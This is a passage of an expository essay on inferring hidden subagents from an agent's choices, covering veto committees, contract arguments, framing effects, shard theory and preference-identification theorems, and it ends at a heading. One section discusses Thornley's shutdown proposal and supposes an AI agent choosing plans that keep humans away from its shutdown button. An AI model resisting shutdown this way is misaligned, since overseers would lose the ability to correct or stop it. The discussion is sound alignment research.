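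Hidden states also weaken the unanimity model's one risky prediction, that an agent won't choose in a cycle. If an agent goes round a cycle twice and then stops, an observer can say that it was in a different hidden state each time, perhaps because it was counting. With enough hidden states, an observer can explain away a cycle in any record of choices. A cycle therefore refutes the unanimity model only if the observer has an independent limit on what the agent can remember, much as a majority model needs an independent limit on the number of voters.

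### The contract argument

Wentworth credits Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, with persuading him that a committee with vetoes does worse because its preferences are incomplete. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that the members would do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes, and that this would complete the committee's preferences.

The example is another pizza order, this time by John and David, whose utilities are:

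| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If John dropped his veto in return for David dropping his, the committee would have a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

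Whether both of them gain depends on which offers they expect. Suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy (leaving out sausage makes the sums shorter). These are their chances of ending up with each pizza, in twenty-sevenths, and their expected utilities:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
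| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 14 | 9 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Both give them up | 1 | 19 | 7 | 2.22 | 2.44 |
| John gives his up; David does so with probability ⅔ | 1 | 17 | 9 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The simple exchange barely helps David, because he loses some of his anchovy. If half the offers were pepperoni and a quarter each were mushroom and anchovy, the exchange would leave him worse off, with 2.09 instead of 2.19. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have the members draw random numbers when they sign the contract to decide who gives up a veto. In the last row of the table, the chance of anchovy is the same as without a contract, and a probability of 3/27 has moved from mushroom to pepperoni, which both members prefer to mushroom.

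This works whenever preferences are strongly incomplete. Anchovy becomes more likely as John's probability of giving up his veto rises, and less likely as David's rises. Both effects are continuous, so some pair of probabilities leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. As long as any strong incompleteness remains, the members can gain by signing another contract. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the process stops only when a utility function can describe the committee.

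The members must be able to bind themselves, agree roughly about which offers are coming, and have enough future offers for gains and losses to balance. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might compensate for disagreement about the offers. One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* points out that some choices happen once and can't be undone, and gives the example of John and David deciding which of them lives. Bargaining can also fail. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that two traders who know only their own valuations can't always make the trades that would benefit both, so subagents that could hide their preferences from each other might not agree on a contract.

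The strangest assumption is that John and David think about future offers when they sign the contract but judge each later swap only by the pizza in front of them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this is inconsistent, but think it makes sense if something else sets the preferences in advance, such as a designer, evolution or the training of a neural network.

### Replies from Thornley and Petersen

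Thornley had a practical reason to object, since he had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI agents that don't resist being shut down. An agent with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, he argued, has no reason to give anything up to get either one. If the contract argument were right, a capable agent might complete its preferences and lose this safeguard.

Thornley's main reply is that an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to judge each swap separately. Suppose it has mushroom and knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, but can't get pepperoni directly. A committee that vetoes swap by swap keeps mushroom. Thornley's Caprice Rule instead compares whole sequences of swaps. It rules out a sequence if another available one ends with a pizza that is better for at least one member and no worse for the others, and lets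 the agent choose arbitrarily among the rest. Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the agent makes the first swap. It may then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni. The agent avoids the loss without a contract and still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

An agent that can't foresee the second swap will end up with mushroom. But Thornley argues that the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences, because it won't know what it has missed. He compares the agent to someone who doesn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won. Only an outside optimiser that can foresee more than the agent would have a reason to complete the agent's preferences. Thornley accepts that training might do this, but says it wouldn't show that capable agents complete their own preferences.

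Even a far-sighted optimiser may have nothing to gain. Thornley imagines a short-sighted agent choosing between A and B. In one situation, taking B would later let it swap for A⁺, so taking A is a mistake. In the other, taking A would later let it swap for B⁺, so taking B is a mistake. If the situations are equally likely and the agent takes A with probability p, its chance of a mistake is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

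whatever p is, so committing the agent to either option doesn't help. If the first situation has a probability of 60%, committing it to B lowers the chance of a mistake to 40%. Giving it foresight would remove the mistake altogether.

Wentworth answers that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which offers it will get. He says the Caprice Rule looks good in small decision trees because those trees list every future trade. He also notes that Thornley's agents are indifferent to filling the gaps in their preferences, and don't prefer to keep them. Thornley agrees that this is a problem for his proposal, since an agent that doesn't mind losing its gaps might lose them for some other reason.

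Thornley treats unknown offers as gambles. Suppose someone can take career A now, or turn it down for a 90% chance of B and a 10% chance of A⁺. The gamble has expected scores of 9 for love and 1.1 for money. The first member of her committee prefers the gamble by 5.84 to 4, and the second prefers A by 6 to 4.26, so she has no preference between them, and taking A isn't a mistake by her own standards.

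Another commenter thought that it was. However the gamble turns out, she gets something that is either better than A or unranked against it, so turning A down seems safe. Thornley shows that this principle leads to a cycle. Let A⁻ and B⁻ be slightly worse versions of A and B, and consider four options, two of which depend on a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | B⁻ | A⁺ |
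| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | A⁻ | B⁺ |

Each option is better than the next if the coin lands one way and unranked against it if the coin lands the other way, and the same is true of option 4 compared with option 1. The principle therefore makes her prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1. This cycle comes from incomplete preferences and a cautious-sounding rule for gambles, but an observer might infer a majority vote from it.

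Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns Thornley's reply into theorems. It builds on Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences and proposes a rule for choosing without them. In Petersen's version, the agent compares whole plans, discards any that it likes less than some alternative, and chooses freely among the rest, except that it avoids any plan it likes less than one it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never follows a plan that it likes less than another available plan. The proof covers decision trees of any size, even when the agent is uncertain about what will happen, so it answers part of Wentworth's complaint about small trees.

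Petersen also asks whether the rule would gradually make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water and arbitrarily sets off towards the hay. Once the mule is walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay. The question is harder when the agent discovers choices it had never considered. If these lead only to outcomes it already knew about, Petersen proves that its choices stay as arbitrary as before. If they lead to new outcomes, the agent may start to act as if it ranked some options it can't compare. However, if the options fall into classes that the agent can rank within but not across, the choice among the best options of each class always stays open.

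Wentworth objects that an agent following this rule effectively completes its preferences at the start. It picks a plan arbitrarily and then acts as if it had a complete ranking that favours that plan. For shutdown, he cares about what the agent does after picking, and it might pick a plan that involves keeping humans away from the shutdown button. Petersen replies that the rule is only one part of Thornley's proposal, which has further requirements to prevent this.

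The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects instead to the use of memory. Suppose an agent trades A for B and is then offered A⁻ for B. Under Thornley's policy, the agent refuses because it could have kept A. Gustafsson replies that A is no longer available and A⁻ is not worse than anything that is, so the agent has no reason at that point to rule out A⁻. Whether or not the policy is rational, it makes the agent's choice between B and A⁻ observably depend on whether the agent once turned down A. An agent with no record of its past choices therefore can't follow the policy.

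### What a capable committee would look like

If Wentworth and Lorell are right, incomplete preferences are a sign of a committee that hasn't yet made its contracts. More capable agents would have fewer gaps in their preferences, and a very capable one might have a complete ranking even though it began as a committee and still has the same members. The absence of gaps would then be weak evidence against vetoes. However, the randomness in the contracts might be detectable across many committees. If David gives up his veto with probability ⅔, about two-thirds of a large set of separately formed committees would prefer pepperoni to anchovy, and the rest would have no preference between the two.

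If Thornley and Petersen are right, capable agents can keep gaps in their preferences, but an observer could easily miss them. In a single long run, the agent would appear to pursue one outcome steadily. The observer would detect the gap only by restarting the agent several times and seeing it choose different plans. This is easier with a neural network than with a person, because the experimenter can erase the network's memory of the previous run.

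Preference gaps that persist in a capable agent can also come from training, without any committee. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes agents that Cullen and colleagues train, with a specially designed reward, to have no preference between histories of different lengths.

### One scale with a threshold

An agent with one goal can also have incomplete preferences if it ignores small differences. Suppose it values three options at 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and prefers one to another only if the difference is more than 1. It prefers the third to the first, but has no preference between the second and either of the others. This is the pattern that the small-improvement test is meant to detect, so an observer who relied on that test would infer at least two vetoers.

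John and David's preferences fit the same explanation. A single eater with this threshold would make the same choices between pairs of pizzas as they do if she valued cheese at −1.2, mushroom at 0, anchovy at 0.6, pepperoni at 1.2 and sausage at 2.4. Gaps decline as agents become more capable, but this doesn't help to separate the two explanations, since a more capable agent might notice smaller differences.

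A pattern involving four options does separate them. Suppose two subagents give these scores:

| | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 4 |
| a⁺ | 2 | 5 |
| b | 4 | 1 |
| b⁺ | 5 | 2 |

The committee's members agree that a⁺ is better than a and that b⁺ is better than b. They disagree about every comparison of a or a⁺ with b or b⁺, so the committee ranks the options within each pair but has no preference across pairs.

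A single scale with a threshold can't produce this pattern. Let v be the value of an option and t the threshold. The two preferences require

v(a⁺) > v(a) + t and v(b⁺) > v(b) + t

Adding these gives v(a⁺) + v(b⁺) > v(a) + v(b) + 2t. But the agent doesn't prefer a⁺ to b, or b⁺ to a, so

v(a⁺) ≤ v(b) + t and v(b⁺) ≤ v(a) + t

Adding these gives v(a⁺) + v(b⁺) ≤ v(a) + v(b) + 2t, which contradicts the first sum. If the agent can notice both improvements on the same scale, it must also notice a difference in at least one comparison across the pairs.

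Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that a fixed threshold on one scale can explain transitive strict preferences over a finite set of options unless they contain one of two patterns. One is the two ranked pairs, and the other is a chain of three options, each preferred to the next, with a fourth option unranked against all three. The chain spans more than two thresholds, so no option can be within one threshold of both ends. Peter Fishburn later showed that if the threshold can vary between options, only the two ranked pairs remain impossible. The chain can then occur if, for instance, the agent finds the fourth option especially hard to judge. The two-pairs test is safer because it rules out a single scale even if the agent judges some options much more coarsely than others.

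The absence of the two pairs doesn't rule out a committee, because a committee may never produce them on the options the observer offers, as John and David's doesn't. Order dimension, the smallest number of vetoers that could produce the preferences, can't replace the test. Issie Rabinovitch proved in 1978 that three vetoers are always enough to reproduce preferences based on a fixed threshold. If the threshold varies, there is no limit to the number needed, so one vague scale could look like a very large committee.

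Finding the two pairs shows that the agent has more than one scale, but not that its subagents have vetoes. Two subagents that took turns at random would also choose a⁺ over a and b⁺ over b every time, and their choices between an option from one pair and an option from the other would vary. An observer can distinguish these cases by repeatedly offering swaps. If each subagent has a veto, the agent will always refuse to swap a for b or b for a. If the subagents take turns, it will accept some swaps in each direction.

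## Theory: framing effects and rules triggered by context

When subagents take turns, either chance or the situation could determine which one chooses. For example, someone might choose lunch by price when the menu shows prices in large type, and by taste when it has photographs. An observer who sees her choice change with the menu's design, while the dishes and prices stay the same, could infer that she has two rules and that the design triggers one or the other.

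In this explanation, a trigger selects one rule at a time, so no votes or vetoes are needed. The observer has to infer both the trigger and the rules.

### Choice with frames

An ordinary choice function records only menus and choices, so it cannot represent the effects of wording. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) add frames, writing the choice from menu A under frame f as c(A, f). A frame is any observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot, the default option in an online shop, and a picture of a casino table on the front of a holiday catalogue.

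They define a class of agents, which they call salient consideration functions, in which each frame triggers a ranking of its own:

c(A, f) = the best option in A according to ≻_f

An observer who knows the frame can refute this model. Within one frame the agent follows a single ranking, so removing an option it didn't choose must not change its choice. Salant and Rubinstein give an example that fails this test. A shopper notices x first, then y, then z, but likes z best and x least. The frame is the number of products she has time to consider. If that number is two, she chooses y when all three are available, because she never gets to z. If the shop runs out of x, she chooses z, even though the frame hasn't changed.

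Passing the test is weaker evidence, because an agent with one utility function and a bias can pass it too. Suppose a customer values three phone plans at 10, 8 and 6, and adds 3 to whichever plan is the default:

| Default | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 8 | 6 | A, B, C |
| B | 10 | 11 | 6 | B, A, C |
| C | 10 | 8 | 9 | A, C, B |

An observer who assumed triggered rules would count three of them. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) develops a bonus explanation for framing in shops, where a "best-seller" banner, for instance, makes a product seem more valuable. A bonus changes the value of only the plan that receives it, so the customer always ranks the other two plans the same way. If making C the default switched her preference from A to B, triggered rules could explain the change, but a bonus for the default couldn't.

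### When the observer can't see the frame

An observer who doesn't know the frames sees only that the agent picks different options from the same menu on different occasions. Salant and Rubinstein show that any such record of choices fits some model with frames.

They also prove a result that connects framing with incomplete preferences. Suppose that each frame triggers a ranking, and that whenever the agent picks x from each of two menus, possibly in different frames, there is a frame in which it picks x from the two menus combined. The record of choices, without the frames, is then exactly what an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences could produce. An observer who overlooked the frames might therefore infer a committee with vetoes.

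The shopper with limited time shows how wrong this could be. If the observer doesn't know how many products she considers each time, she will seem to prefer one product to another only when she both likes it better and notices it earlier. A committee of two vetoers would behave the same way, but here one of the "vetoers" is just the order in which she notices products, and the observer can't tell from the record which one. An observer who could control her time would easily find out, because she takes the product she notices first when she has time to consider only one of two, and the one she likes better when she has time for both.

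Hidden frames can also produce choices that vetoes can't explain. Salant and Rubinstein imagine someone who ranks x over y over z, takes the best option when she is in a good mood, and takes the worst when she is in a bad one. She never takes y when offered all three, but in pairs she sometimes takes it over x and sometimes over z. Vetoes could explain this only if she always chose x over y or always chose z over y, and she does neither. The pattern is evidence for a switch of some kind even if the observer knows nothing about her moods.

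### One ranking for each kind of menu

Kalai and colleagues treat the menu itself as the context. Their diner, who switches from chicken to steak when frog's legs are available, can't have a single ranking, because steak would have to be both above chicken and below it. His two rankings are:

- without frog's legs on the menu: chicken, steak;
- with frog's legs on the menu: steak, chicken, frog's legs.

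The trigger is a single fact about the menu, and the diner doesn't even have to order the dish that sets it off.

N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choice function over N options. Let b be an option that the agent does not choose from the full menu. Each other option gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the agent picks an option other than b, the ranking headed by that option explains the choice. If it picks b, the menu must lack at least one option, and the ranking headed by a missing option puts b above everything else on the menu.

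Kalai and colleagues also prove that almost all choice functions need this many rankings when N is large. Suppose that 28 rankings could explain an agent's choices among 30 options. At least two options, a and b, then come first in none of the rankings. Each ranking puts one of these two above the other, and we can label them so that at most 14 rankings put a above b. The agent then can't choose a from any menu that includes a, b and the top options of those rankings, because those rankings put their top options above a, and the others put b above a. There are at least 16,384 such menus, and an agent that chose at random would almost certainly pick a from at least one of them. The paper's bound allows for every possible a, b and set of top options, and it implies that 28 rankings can explain fewer than one in 10^229 choice functions on 30 options.

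*Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) concludes that counting rankings is not very effective for distinguishing choice functions when there are many options, because nearly all the functions get the same score. This criticism is fair for typical choice functions, but it also implies that an agent with 30 options and only two rankings would be very unusual, and that its choices would call for a simple explanation.

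Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, prove that finding the smallest set of rankings is NP-complete when the observer has choices from an arbitrary collection of menus, so no known method is fast in every case. The search is easier relative to the amount of data if the observer has seen the agent choose from every menu, but 30 options make more than a billion menus.

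### Why the trigger has to be simple

A small number of rankings can still misdescribe a simple mechanism, as it does for the guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Kalai and colleagues' proof shows where her log₂N rankings come from. With four slices, numbered from the largest, these two rankings reproduce all her choices:

- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 3, 4, 1, 2

The second ranking applies when the plate holds exactly one of the two largest slices, and the first applies otherwise. To extend the model to eight slices, the observer applies the four-slice rankings separately to the four largest slices and the four smallest, and adds a third ranking for plates with exactly one of the four largest. Each doubling of the number of slices adds another ranking and a condition for when it applies, though the guest still just looks for the second-largest slice.

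Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that counting rankings is crude. They say the explanation of the diner's choices is appealing partly because it is easy to say when each ranking applies, and they call for research on models with more structure. The cake example supports their view, because it needs only two rankings, as the diner does, but its trigger is implausible: it depends on whether exactly one of the two largest slices is available.

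A simple trigger doesn't guarantee separate rules either. Another of their examples is a recruiter who finds the field with the most applicants and hires the best person in it. With five fields, the smallest model has five rankings, and the trigger is easy to state. But each is the same ranking of candidates with a different field moved to the top, so it would be more natural to say he has one ranking and a policy about fields.

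The count can also be far too high. With 100 candidates, it takes at least 41 rankings to explain the choices of a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right line. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these choices may be better explained by two opposed considerations that the voter balances every time. If so, both considerations are always active, rather than triggered by context.

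### Shard theory

These economic models don't explain how an agent would come to have several rules. Shard theory, which the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022, offers an explanation. They argue that human values are collections of heuristics that particular contexts activate, and that people learn them from crude, innate rewards. When a child gets juice, the reward strengthens whatever brain activity led to it. Over time she develops a "juice shard", which becomes active in situations like the ones where she got juice before and makes her favour plans that lead to more.

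*Shard Theory*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, applies the same idea to neural networks. When a shard leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits that implement it, so it becomes more likely to trigger on similar inputs. Advanced AI might then have a "mishmash of contextually activated desires" (introduction to an interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP, 2023) rather than a single utility function that it pursues coherently.

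If trained agents have shards, framing effects are easy to explain, since a change of wording could activate different shards. But several shards can be active together, and Turner and Pope describe them as bidding for plans, which makes the theory harder to test from choices. Suppose a child can have a juice pouch, which is worth 3 to her juice shard, or a game with friends, which is worth 2 to her friendship shard. In the kitchen the juice shard is fully active and the friendship shard half active, so the bids are 3 for juice and 1 for the game. In the playground the activation levels are reversed, and the game wins by 2 to 1.5. A child with no shards who cared about both things, but paid more attention to juice in the kitchen and to friends in the playground, would make the same choices.

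The overview also suggests that sophisticated shards might negotiate with each other. Depending on how they negotiated, they could produce cycles or gaps in the agent's preferences as well as framing effects. Any of these violations would fit the theory, so none is strong evidence for it.

Some critics also say that most of what is true in shard theory was already in the literature on predictive processing and on minds made of many agents. Others think that Turner and Pope underrate genes, because many human preferences and biases are partly heritable. Turner replies that genes could influence these traits by adjusting how people learn, without specifying any value directly. For an observer of choices, the main difficulty is that the theory has no agreed mathematical form, so it is unclear how many neurons make a shard, or what pattern of choices would show that an agent has no shards.

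### One evaluator with a reference point

Tversky and his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained framing without assuming that people switch between decision rules. As *Quantum Decision Theory* (2024) summarises their account, a person first builds a mental representation of the decision and then chooses between the options as she has represented them. The wording can change her representation without changing how she evaluates it.

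For example, suppose someone values a gain of x at √x and a loss of x at −2√x, and judges a gamble by the average of these values, weighted by probability. She has £600 at stake and can either accept a certain result or take a gamble with a one-in-three chance of keeping everything and a two-in-three chance of losing it all. The certain result can be described as "keep £200 of the £600", encouraging her to measure outcomes from £0, or as "lose £400 of the £600", encouraging her to measure them from £600.

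| Wording | Value of the certain result | Value of the gamble | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep £200" | √200 = 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 = 8.2 | Certain result |
| "Lose £400" | −2√400 = −40 | ⅔ × −2√600 = −32.7 | Gamble |

Under either wording, she ends up with £200 if she declines the gamble, and the gamble is the same. Her choice changes because her reference point, the amount she counts from, has changed. She uses the same formula throughout, though an observer might infer a cautious rule for gains and a bold rule for losses.

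The square root causes this flip by making each extra pound matter less than the one before. Any other power between 0 and 1 would give the same flip, and with a power of exactly 1 she would be indifferent under both wordings. *Framing Matters* (2026), a study of framing in language models, lists loss aversion among the phenomena that researchers have linked to framing effects. The factor of 2 represents loss aversion here, because it makes losses count for more than equal gains, but it doesn't contribute to the flip because it doubles both numbers in the second row.

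This evaluator also fits Salant and Rubinstein's model of triggered rankings, because each reference point gives her a ranking, so two wordings are not enough to tell her apart from someone with two rules. A third reference point could help. Suppose she expected £300. The certain result is now £100 short, which she values at −20. The gamble offers a one-in-three chance of a £300 gain and a two-in-three chance of a £300 loss, which she values at −17.3 on average, so she gambles. If she had expected £200, she would have taken the certain result. Her formula predicts that she switches only once, when her expectation passes about £258, whereas two unrelated rules for "keep" and "lose" would predict nothing about these cases.

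The test depends on knowing what she expects, which the observer may be able to influence but can't see. Response times could provide further evidence. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) proposes using them to find out which of two frames leads most people to the choice they truly prefer. The method assumes that people have a true preference that frames can distort, which is plausible for someone who chooses by a single formula. If the frame determines which of several rules runs, there may be no such preference to recover.

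### Weights that depend on the menu

A single evaluator can also explain the diner's switch from chicken to steak. In the theory that Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2011), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, propose, people give extra weight to whatever stands out about a product compared with the average on offer. In a simplified version, the diner compares each dish's quality and price with the menu's averages and counts whichever differs by the larger percentage twice. Suppose these are the dishes, with quality measured by what the food is worth to him:

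| | Quality | Price | Value, two dishes | Value, three dishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | £36 | £10 | 16 | 16 |
| Steak | £42 | £16 | 10 | 68 |
| Frog's legs | £36 | £22 | | −8 |

With only chicken and steak on the menu, price stands out for both, so the diner subtracts it twice and orders the chicken. Adding frog's legs raises the average price to exactly £16. The steak's price no longer stands out but its quality does, so he counts its quality twice and orders the steak.

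He follows one procedure, and the menu affects it only through the average quality and average price of the dishes. Two changes to the menu could distinguish this procedure from a rule triggered by frog's legs. If the restaurant replaced the frog's legs with another dish of the same quality and price, the averages would stay the same and he should still order steak. If it kept the frog's legs but cut their price to £11, the average price would fall to about £12, the steak's price would stand out again, and he should go back to chicken.

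### Menus that carry information

The diner might also have learned something from the menu. Frog's legs suggest a skilled kitchen, which is more likely to cook a good steak. Suppose he values a good steak at 10, chicken at 6 and a bad steak at 0, and initially thinks the kitchen is equally likely to be good or bad. If 60% of good kitchens and 10% of bad ones serve frog's legs, seeing them on the menu raises the chance of a good kitchen to 86%. The steak is then worth 8.6 to him on average, so he orders it. If the menu doesn't list them, the chance falls to 31% and the steak is worth 3.1 on average, so he orders the chicken. He ranks good steak, chicken and bad steak the same way in both cases.

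An observer could test this by telling the diner how good the kitchen is, or that somebody drew the menu at random. If he was only using the menu as a clue to the kitchen's quality, he should stop switching. Experimenters who randomised the options have still found many menu effects, so what people infer from the menu can't explain all of them.

Information can also lead people to choose the second-best option. Kalai and colleagues cite the economist Daniel McFadden's remark that people tend to order the second-cheapest wine in a restaurant, perhaps because they suspect that the cheapest is undrinkable. The guest who avoids the largest slice of cake does so out of politeness, but an observer who saw only the choices would infer the same set of rankings for the diner and the guest.

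Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. Kalai and colleagues accept this. If they knew that the guest didn't want to seem greedy, they would include in the description of each slice whether taking it would seem greedy, and would reject an explanation that used multiple rankings, even if it used very few.

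Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that this remedy needs a limit, because if every feature of a decision became part of the options, each option would occur in only one decision and no two choices could conflict. To decide which features belong to the options, they suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the choice. The colour of a car stays the same whoever picks it, so it belongs to the car. A condition that refers to the person choosing, such as when she makes the decision, belongs to the frame. They accept that other analysts may classify features differently.

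By this standard, seeming greedy is part of the frame, because the guest doesn't seem greedy if her host serves her. Sen, and Kalai and colleagues, would count it as part of the slice. The two approaches differ on whether her choices are inconsistent. Under either one, the host can learn about her goals by cutting the cake and handing her the largest piece, because if she is pleased to get it, she wanted the most cake all along.

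## Theory: how far choices alone can identify the parts

All three inferences need outside evidence, such as what the host learns by handing the guest a slice of cake instead of watching her choose. Choices alone fit too many structures. Majority voting can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences, and N − 1 triggered rankings can produce any choice function over N options. Similar results hold for almost every way of combining several sets of preferences.

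### Enough selves can explain any choices

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, study agents that combine the preferences of several selves, their word for subagents. They prove that even if the observer knows exactly how the agent combines these preferences, the model typically has no testable implications unless the observer limits the number of selves.

Their result relates the number of selves to the number of times the agent violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the axiom behind menu effects. An agent violates IIA if it picks an option from one menu but passes it over on a smaller menu that still contains it. Here are three agents choosing among three options:

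| | From x, y and z | From x and y | From y and z | From x and z | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent agent | x | x | y | x | 0 |
| Cyclic agent | x | x | y | z | 1 |
| Agent that picks its third choice | z | x | y | x | 2 |

The cyclic agent picks x from the full menu but not when z is the only alternative. The last agent picks z from the full menu but not from either pair that contains it.

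Plurality voting, in which each self votes for its favourite on the menu and the option with the most votes wins, gives a simple illustration of why more violations can call for more selves. One self with the ranking x, y, z accounts for the consistent agent. To turn it into the cyclic agent, we need to reverse the choice between x and z without disturbing the others. Six more selves with these rankings will do it:

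- z, x, y
- z, y, x
- x, z, y
- x, y, z
- y, z, x (two selves)

These six split evenly on every menu except x and z, where z wins by four votes to two. The original self therefore decides the other menus, while z beats x by four votes to three. Seven selves are enough for one violation. Each further violation takes another six, so 13 selves can produce the agent that picks its third choice.

Ambrus and Rozen find a linear relationship of this kind for a broad class of aggregation rules. In an earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), they show that if the rule is also unaffected by the scale of the utilities, an agent generally needs at most five "reasons" for every "mistake". An agent with 10 options could make a mistake on 1,012 menus, leaving out the full menu and those with a single option. If each menu counts as at most one mistake, about 5,000 selves can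 explain anything the agent might do, while the model with triggered rankings needs only nine.

The relationship gives only a minimum for what a given number of selves can produce. A hundred selves can produce any record with up to about 20 violations, but a much smaller group might produce some of those records too. An observer who counts 20 violations therefore can't conclude that the agent has a hundred selves, or even ten.

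*Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions* (Green and Hojman, 2015) proves a related theorem for agents that give different weights to different rankings. It assumes the aggregation rule is monotonic, meaning that an agent that chooses an option will still choose it if weight moves to rankings that place it higher. Almost every monotonic rule can produce any choice function if the observer is free to choose the weights.

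The proof starts with an agent that weights all possible rankings equally, so every menu ends in a tie. Small changes in the weights then break the ties. With four options there are 24 rankings, and because their weights must add up to 1, only 23 can vary freely. There are 17 ties to break: one for each pair, two for each menu of three and three for the full menu. For almost every rule, changing the weights can break each tie in either direction without affecting the others, so some choice of weights gives every menu any desired winner.

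### The same choices under different voting rules

Knowing the number of voters would still not always reveal how they vote. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* considers agents that can accept several options from a menu, or none. In one example, a mother will rent any film that is the favourite of at least one of her two children. Suppose she has a third child who is happy with any film, and she rents only films that a majority of the three would accept. A film that either of the first two likes best gets at least two votes, and any other film gets only one. She therefore accepts the same films under majority rule as she did when one child's support was enough.

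With 100 easy-going children added to the original two, a rule that required more than 99% support would give the same result. The paper proves that all such thresholds share one testable condition: an option that the agent accepts from a menu must remain acceptable on any smaller menu that contains it. In the proof, voters can have any preferences, even cyclic ones. Different thresholds may need different numbers of voters to explain the same choices, so an observer who knew the number of voters could sometimes rule out a threshold.

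Green and Hojman, in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, accept that several sets of preferences usually explain the same choices. They characterise all of those sets and use them to calculate bounds on how much a change helps or harms the agent. This approach suits an economist evaluating a policy, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know which of the sets, if any, exists inside the agent.

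### Goals and planning flaws

So far, we have assumed that each self knows what it wants and votes accordingly. The problem gets worse if the agent might also be bad at pursuing its goals. Suppose that an agent picks x over y, y over z and z over x. It may rank the options x, y, z and make a mistake whenever it chooses between x and z. It could equally well rank them y, z, x and always make a mistake between x and y, or rank them z, x, y and always make a mistake between y and z. Each explanation involves one goal and one flaw, but the agent's favorite option is different in each.

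Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R, which specifies what it wants, and a planner p, which turns reward functions into behaviour and contains all of the agent's biases. They assume that an observer knows the agent's policy π, meaning what it would do in every situation, and looks for a pair with p(R) = π. Any reward function can belong to such a pair, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

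The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and they point out three absurd explanations that are very simple by this standard:

- the agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π whatever it wants;
- the agent wants to do exactly what it does in each situation, and succeeds;
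- the agent wants to avoid exactly what it does, and always takes the worst available action.

A program for any pair that fits the behaviour can be turned into a program for π by adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself. But each absurd explanation needs only a few lines in addition to a program for π. If K is the length of the shortest program, and c and c′ are small constants,

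K(absurd pair) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(any fitting pair) + c′

A preference for simplicity therefore can't rule out the absurd explanations. It also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which the agent wants the opposite and its planner pursues the reverse of what the agent wants. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes only a short instruction, so the two explanations have nearly the same complexity.

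Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any sensible explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to include the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so choosing one account of somebody's biases adds information that isn't in the behaviour. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is informal because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

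They also acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest program. They reply that such a language would be contrived, since any reasonable one can express operations like running a planner or reversing a sign in a few lines. This seems right, but it makes their conclusion depend on a judgement about which languages are reasonable.

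A better objection is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what nearly rational behaviour looks like. They don't think people could have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone, but they hope the rest could be inferred from a few of them and enough data. The assumptions could be modest. For example, an observer might assume that an agent usually picks the option it wants more, which rules out a planner that always picks the option it wants least.

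Their theorem also covers only the agent's behavior. A planner that ignores its reward function can have the same policy as one that uses it, but the two compute that policy differently. An observer who could examine those computations would have evidence that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Committees as descriptions and as mechanisms

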